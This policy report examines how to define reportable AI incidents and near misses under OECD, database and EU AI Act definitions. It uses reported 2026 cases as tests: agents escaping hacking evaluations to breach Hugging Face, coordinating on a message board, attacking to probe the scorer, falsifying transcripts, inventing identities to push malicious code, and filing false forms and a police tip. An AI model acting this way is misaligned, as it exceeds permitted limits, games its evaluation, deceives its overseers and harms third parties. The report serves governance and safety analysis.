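# Defining reportable incidents and near misses for AI agents acting in shared environments

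## What an incident-reporting rule has to specify

An incident-reporting rule requires or invites someone to tell an authority or another body when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have well-established rules of this kind. The rules for artificial intelligence are recent, and their writers do not yet agree on what an "incident" is.

The disagreement matters a good deal for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or networks with limited human direction. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent acts without waiting for that decision. It often acts in a shared environment, meaning a system such as the internet, a platform or a test network where its actions can affect people, organisations or other agents outside its operator's control.

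Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to compare prices for surgical gloves. The agent may look at offers but may not buy, a limit borrowed from an illustration in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. But it orders €4,000 worth of gloves from a wholesaler. The company that trained the model or built the agent is the developer (EU law calls it the provider). The practice, which put the agent to use under its own authority, is the deployer. The operator is whoever runs the agent when it acts. This may be the practice itself, a software firm that hosts the agent for hundreds of practices, or, in a safety test, an outside evaluator. The wholesaler, which has packed and shipped the unwanted gloves, is an affected party. It sees an order like any other. The practice sees a charge on its card, and the operator can see from its logs that the agent had no permission to buy.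 The developer is best placed to find out whether the same model does the same thing elsewhere.

### What the reports are for

Whether anyone should report the gloves depends on the purpose of reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, dams and pesticides, and sorted them by two goals, safety learning and accountability for harm. They raise a third purpose, emergency response, when discussing timing. An early notice lets a government decide whether it has to step in while the company keeps investigating.

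For emergency response, a report is useful only while someone can still act on it. The trigger therefore has to be something an engineer on duty can recognise within hours without knowing the cause, such as severe harm that is under way or about to happen. The threshold also has to be high, because a team that is called about every unwanted order will soon stop answering.

A rule meant to help people learn from incidents needs a much broader definition, since most of what goes wrong in a complex system hurts nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A definition that starts from harm would exclude most of these incidents. Wei and Heim note that near misses would be as valuable for AI only if AI failures follow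 similar proportions, which is plausible but unproven.

Accountability means making someone answer for harm, through a penalty or an order to put things right. This goal favours a definition that requires a responsible party and harm that has already happened, in wording that would hold up in a dispute. Some evidence suggests that such rules change behaviour. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to US state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

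These purposes conflict. An engineer who expects a fine will keep quiet about a mistake that hurt nobody, and Wei and Heim found that systems pursuing both learning and accountability are rare. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids this conflict by separating reporting from the regulator. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but a railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI reporting would succeed as aviation reporting has, because developers compete hard and already withhold technical information. They suggest building separate systems for separate goals, which implies that one definition of "incident" will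 probably not suit all of them.

Current incident-reporting forms collect different information, which shows that their purpose is still unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that the European Commission's draft form concentrates on identifying the product, including its serial numbers and software versions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) form covers the setting in more detail, including how much autonomy the system had and whether several systems interacted. When an agent has placed an order on someone else's platform, most of the relevant information is about the setting.

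### The parts of a rule

A rule that an organisation can actually follow has to settle eight things.

| Part | What it settles | Choices in the glove case |
|---|---|---|
| Covered party | Who has to report | The developer, the practice or the hosting firm |
| Covered system | Which AI systems fall under the rule | Every agent, or only agents built on the most capable models |
| Triggering event | What kind of occurrence counts | A loss, a breach of instructions or a narrow escape |
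| Threshold | How serious the occurrence must be | Any unwanted order, or only a loss above a set sum |
| Required knowledge | What the reporter must know or suspect before the duty begins | That an order went out, or that the agent and not an employee placed it |
| Deadline | How long the reporter has, and from what moment | Hours or weeks, from the order or from its discovery |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | A regulator, a body without power to punish, or the wholesaler |
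| Consequence of silence | What a party risks by not reporting | A fine, or nothing |

The triggering event and its threshold together make up the reporting trigger. Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, which cover much of the same material and add the policy goal of the system, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. Deadline and required knowledge are not among the seven, but a legal duty should specify them separately because the sooner a report is due, the less its author can know. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim propose a phased report, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later.

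Existing laws vary the deadline, and sometimes the recipient, with the severity of the event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. California allows 15 days for a report to its Office of Emergency Services, but 24 hours for a report to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The dates in a report can also be ambiguous. The Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but no formal definition of it, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

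Two cases described by Wei and Heim suggest that a company will read a reporting trigger as narrowly as its wording allows. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers told the road-safety regulator that the problems were not safety-related, and in one case the company later recalled cars for those same problems. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw complaints about breaches fall by 13.1%. A very low threshold causes a different problem, because the recipient gets too many useless reports.

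There are still few mandatory rules to learn from. By Wei and Heim's count, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York has since adopted California's definition in the final version of its own act.

### What counts as an AI incident

Much of the later work on definitions starts from the OECD's. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, begin with a split between harm that has happened and harm that might. An *AI incident*, in their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads "directly or indirectly" to any of these harms:

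- injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of a *serious AI incident* has the same structure but a higher threshold: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD aligned this wording with the draft EU AI Act, where "serious incident" is the term that triggers the duty to report. Each jurisdiction still has to decide how severe a harm must be to count as serious. The term *AI hazard* covers occurrences and conditions that have not caused such harm but "could plausibly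 lead" to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, along with standing weaknesses in a system's design, training or operating context.

Two of their clarifications are directly relevant to agents: incidents can arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, "including agentic AI systems", and financial loss counts as harm to property. The basic definition sets no minimum sum, so the practice's €4,000 would be enough for an AI incident, though hardly for a serious one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes the aim of this deliberate breadth as a shared reference point that leaves each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, kept the same definitions and added a reporting format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for both voluntary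 and compulsory systems.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, defines incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. A system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For a near harm, the system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have interrupted that chain. The database counts a near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

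So the two bodies disagree about events in which nobody came to harm. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler finds the glove order odd, rings the practice and cancels it before any money moves. The archive can record that as an incident if a public source documents it, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. If a spending cap inside the agent blocks the order instead, the archive would usually leave the event out because a safeguard worked, but the OECD's "could plausibly lead" is broad enough to include it. They also differ on proof. The archive records allegations without ruling on them, which suits an archive but would be a weak basis for a fine. It also normally excludes model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use.

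Other databases add to the range of events counted as incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examines entries in the AIAAIC Repository, another public database, including one about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. The repository lists this as an incident, but it does not meet the OECD definition in the earlier wording that the paper used.

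Wei and Heim reported that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Their working definition covers both harm events and near misses, but they did not claim it was ideal or ready for use in a rule. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU, require harm to have occurred, while broader ones also include events that could have caused harm. They add that the EU, California and New York laws define only narrower categories and leave the general term "incident" undefined. Discussions at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included consistent terminology for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST is now considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and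 for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also raises the question of how to count incidents, which the older definitions barely address. A failure that recurs, or a model that causes harm across many deployments, could count as one incident or many. Suppose the glove agent makes the same €4,000 mistake at 40 practices in a week. If each mistake is a separate incident, all of them fall below a €100,000 reporting threshold, but if they are a single incident of €160,000, it exceeds the threshold. The OECD's phrase "series of events" leaves room for combining small incidents into a serious one but doesn't specify when to do so. The AI Incident Database allows a record for a whole campaign alongside records for single events within it, which works well in an archive but would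 be awkward in a statute.

### Harm, departure and closeness

Behind the competing wordings are three kinds of definition, and they differ in what someone has to establish before an event counts.

A definition based on harm suits accountability because affected parties can often see the outcome for themselves and a court can test it. But it makes reporting depend on luck, since the same action by an agent is an incident only if the clerk at the wholesaler isn't paying attention. It also delays reporting until somebody has lost something.

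A definition based on departure from permitted behaviour compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the US guidance of October 2026 on "control incidents" as covering significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by the operator. Under this definition the clerk makes no difference, because the order was a departure as soon as the agent placed it. But the result depends on what the operator permitted. If the practice had never told the agent not to buy, there might be no departure to report, and a careless operator would look better than a careful one. Outsiders can rarely check, because the operator holds the instructions and the logs. The definition also misses harm caused by permitted actions. If the practice does let the agent buy, and it picks latex gloves that set off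 a patient's allergy, the agent has broken no instruction.

A definition based on closeness to harm includes events that a harm-based rule misses because luck prevented the harm, so it is the most useful for learning. But it requires judging what could have happened, and honest people will disagree about that. The OECD's "could plausibly lead" and the database's "could readily have produced harm" already give different answers about the spending cap, and a company deciding whether to report itself has good reason to prefer the stricter reading.

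Legislators can combine the three. One branch of California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Actual harm isn't required, but a departure alone isn't enough, because the developer must also judge how much the risk has increased.

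## Agent events of 2026 used as test cases

Five events from 2026 are much harder cases for a definition than a simple one such as an order of dental gloves. Each involved between one and about 1,200 agents, and the affected parties included software companies, a police department and two national governments. In four of the five, agents taking part in a test acted on systems outside it.

Most of these tests measured hacking ability. The agent gets a simulated network and has to break into it, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Testers commonly switch off the filters that stop a released model from hacking, to see what the model can do without them. That is reasonable as long as the agent's actions can't affect anything outside the simulation. Most of the evidence about cases where they did comes from the organisations that ran the agents, which had the logs but also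 had reputations to protect.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had already reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had been taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

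In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. From 8 July, agents found ways to reach the public internet from the test environment. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to get into its production infrastructure.

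The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data from users' datasets, some of which they placed in public repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also used a customer's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 to store stolen credentials and tools, and they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal said its own platform was not breached. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

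OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The most widely quoted figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck with one began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software repository, which one agent turned into a message board. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

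The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work traceable to the coordinator. Agents also developed conventions for halting or vetoing one another's actions, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

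The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. Some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record to show a different command from the one they had run.

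METR's access was unusually good but limited. The team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It worked from data that OpenAI supplied, missed a small fraction of the agents' communication, and relied for much of the reading on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The counts are therefore good estimates. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the following dates come largely from OpenAI's own account.

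- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. In an unrelated training run, agents used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository there.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
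- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the shared software repository. They took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **11 July:** Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who summarises the company's own report on his website.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read of the breach, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
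- **19 July:** An alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents that had gained extensive control of its own research infrastructure.
- **20 July:** Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and made the matter public the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the breach, and OpenAI identified the agent, model and operator behind it. This attribution came nine days after the first entry into production. It might have taken longer without the alert of 19 July, which concerned activity that played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Counted from the sightings in late May, the delay was about eight weeks.

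### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The Hugging Face agents broke out of a test environment. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a British test caused trouble without needing to break out, because the testers had given them internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because nobody had thought this necessary with earlier models. AISI counted 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol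 took the other two in a single run.

The 19 that AISI counts are distinct actions. AISI says they were not separate incidents, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages directly to real people.

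Agents contacted one another here too, though on a far smaller scale than at OpenAI. One left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found the instructions and followed them.

AISI found no resulting harm "to the best of our knowledge", according to the technical report quoted on Willison's weblog, but it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The attempts failed largely because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI judged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

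The permissive conditions explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and exceeded its scope anyway. AISI remains unsure how far the agent recognised that the people it was dealing with were real.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, and approached other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, a week after discovery. A second outside tester disclosed incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*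 (2026).

### Anthropic's breaches and web forms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for such events only after OpenAI's announcement. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found the three incidents described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Four of the six hit the same organisation and count as one incident.

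The three incidents had a common cause. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside evaluator whose test environment Anthropic was using. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

In one incident, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in every run that the target was real, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic considers this incident's impact the most serious of the three.

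Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to gain further access. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then mistakenly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

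An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations; neither had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without the review.

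The review missed a separate batch of transcripts, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains. In August, a much larger scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth breach, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into a third party's system in January. Six runs in 141,006 is therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because it includes only what the first search found.

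Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Its longer assessment in September identified two recurring faults in the models: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A report written in July would therefore have given a different cause from one written in September, although the facts of the three breaches were the same. METR has agreed to review the incidents independently for an initial term of eight weeks.

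In October Anthropic disclosed more events, which it found by extending its search from hacking tests to any task in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company regards these as less severe, with "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. They included 20 US visa applications that an agent submitted through a live State Department website. The department processed none of them because all were incomplete. Anthropic's published account mentions a model that could not use a practice version of a government form and submitted the real one instead, but does not name the agency.

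Reports differ on when the visa applications were filed, so it is unclear how long they went unnoticed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. Anthropic told officials on 8 October 2026. The longest delay was therefore about 14 months by the official's dates, or about five months by HuffPost Greece's. PJ Media is a commentary site but attributes its dates to the State Department, while HuffPost Greece credits Anthropic's website and the Washington Post, so neither version is clearly more reliable.

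The false police tip has firmer dates. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, had instructions to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media. The reported figure of 72 days correctly measures the time from the submission to Anthropic's discovery, but the police were not told until 81 days after the submission.

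Other agents got around restrictions on public data. When asked to find where a photograph was taken, Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found to query a government property map directly. For a statistics task, it obtained data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The administration took a harsher view than the company. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, spoke of the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". So the same forms count as minor or as fraud, depending on whether one judges them by their effects or by what the agent had permission to do.

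### The Medicare portal and Irregular's other tests

In June, an OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this in September. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interfered with US government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget.

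The harm in the Medicare case is a loss of confidentiality. Its seriousness depends on what the files contained, since non-public files can include anything from a draft help page to a patient's medical history. OpenAI is an American company and the affected party is the Australian government, so reporting the incident only to a US authority would not have notified Australia.

Models from Meta and Google also committed breaches during tests run by Irregular, so the operator was the evaluator rather than the developer. Anthropic could search its own transcripts once it had reason to, but an outside evaluator may hold the only full record of a test, and then the developer has nothing to report until the evaluator contacts it. However, an evaluator that works for several developers can notice when models from different companies go wrong in the same kind of test.

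### The five cases compared

Unless otherwise noted, the delay in the last column is the time from the event until the affected party learned whose agent was responsible. Anthropic's case has two rows because the breaches and the web forms differ so much in harm. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Case | Harm | Number of agents | Operator | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Production systems breached, credentials and private data copied | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | OpenAI | Hugging Face found the breach, OpenAI the source | 9 days |
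| UK test | None found | Agents in 10 of 122 runs | AISI | AISI's security team | 3 days to discovery, at most 10 to GitHub's notice |
| Anthropic: breaches | Credentials and production data taken, malicious package run on 15 systems | Agents in 6 runs, plus the January case | Anthropic, using Irregular's test environment | Anthropic | Up to nearly 4 months, and about 7 months to discovery of the January case |
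| Anthropic: web forms | 20 incomplete visa applications, one false police tip | One for the tip, – for the visas | Anthropic | Anthropic | 81 days for the tip, up to 5 or 14 months for the visas |
| Medicare portal | Non-public files opened | One | – (developer: OpenAI) | – | About 3 months |
| Meta and Google models | Breaches during tests | – | Irregular | – | – |

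## Serious incident: the definition in European law

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident once but creates two duties to report one. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the AI Office, which supervises those models within the European Commission. The agents in the 2026 cases ran on general-purpose models, so Article 55 matters more for them. But the Commission wrote its detailed explanation of the definition for Article 73, so anyone applying Article 55 has to borrow from that explanation.

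### The definition and how the Commission reads it

Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

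The list resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident but leaves out harm to communities. An incident qualifies only if one of the listed outcomes has already occurred. The definition therefore excludes cases in which an agent nearly caused a death or broke its instructions without hurting anyone.

The Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to reach the performance that the provider promised in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". An agent that leaves its test environment easily meets this standard, so whether the event is reportable depends almost entirely on the causal link and the list of harms.

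The causal test is also broad. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it, and a probable cause is enough. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers from the wrong treatment. The misreading still counts as a cause even though the doctor chose the treatment. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), takes such examples as a sign that the Commission wants the reporting duty to apply widely. However, the Commission would count indirect harm only where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way.

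The harms themselves are much narrower. Serious harm to health includes life-threatening injuries, conditions that require a hospital stay, and serious psychological illness. Disruption to critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and networks behind essential services, must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples are the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a power substation that takes years to replace. If an agent shut down a regional rail network for a weekend, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible.

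The wording on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious", but the Commission adds its own threshold. In its view, only a breach that significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter "on a large scale" should be reportable, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. This is hard to reconcile with the loan example, where refusing one borrower seems to be enough.

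The Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The size of the loss is not decisive, though it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Whether the damage is permanent and whether it affects people's livelihoods also matter. The test works for a wrecked machine but poorly for stolen data, because a database still works after someone has copied it. The dental practice's €4,000 order would not qualify either, since the gloves are usable and the practice has only paid for something it didn't want.

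Companies have objected that they cannot build procedures around such terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that the definition's terms are often undefined or vague. The Commission intends its guidance, which comes with a reporting template, to clarify them, but it does so only in part. The 5% figure is almost the only number in the Commission's reading of the harms, and "large scale" has no figure attached. The guidance lists "disruption in social and economic activities" as one sign of a serious disruption, a description that could fit an ordinary strike. Latham & Watkins also point to the numerous placeholders in the draft, and Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises its focus on single agents.

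### Article 73: deadlines and an uncertain start

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may therefore have to report before it is sure that its system was responsible, but only after harm has occurred.

A serious incident must be reported no later than two days after discovery if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if it involves a death, and 15 days for the other harms. Each period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which the Commission reads as a serious incident that also harms collective interests across several member states.

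Two days is very little time to establish that a disruption is irreversible, so providers may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The Commission wants them to do this when they are still unsure whether the disruption is irreversible.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which according to Latham & Watkins can include a recall or a ban on sale. Failure to report can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

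The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline, publishing a draft on 26 September and taking comments until 7 November. At the end of May 2026, the page for the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed.

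It is also unclear whether Article 73 applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, a package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If the amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, Article 73 binds nobody until those rules apply. If they postponed only the requirements for designing and documenting such systems, some providers may have owed reports since August 2026. A delay seems more likely, because a duty to report on high-risk systems makes little sense before the rest of the high-risk regime is in place. But this is an inference from the Act's structure, and a provider that has had a serious incident would be unwise to rely on it.

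### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Omnibus question makes little difference to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their main reporting duty is in Article 55. That article covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on the scale of the whole EU market. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty existed before the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

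The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed in 2025, sets the deadlines in days that Article 55 leaves out. Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its time limits. They match those of Article 73 except in two rows.

| Harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
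| Widespread infringement | 2 days | – |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | – | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, a signatory sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. This rule would spare the maker of the glove agent 40 separate reports, but it does not settle whether the 40 losses count together towards the threshold.

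The five-day row is the most important one for agents. It covers cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the theft of a model is reportable. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would also fit this wording, because exfiltration doesn't depend on who moves the weights. A copy made inside the developer's own network would be harder to fit, because the weights haven't left the network.

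However, none of the four harms in Article 3(49) is a cybersecurity breach. The Code's category could be an extension, in which case signatories have promised more than the Act clearly requires, and other companies could argue that they need not report a breach alone. It could also be read as setting a shorter deadline for breaches that cause one of the listed harms. Whether a company must report a breach that caused none of those harms depends on which reading is correct. The draft guidance does not settle this because the Commission expressly excluded Article 55 from it.

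The Code's signatories also recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells training on AI rules, adds that the Code mentions near misses in its measures on assessing risk but does not make them reportable under Commitment 9.

### Whether the duty covers tests

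Most of the 2026 events began in tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But MLex (2026) found that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

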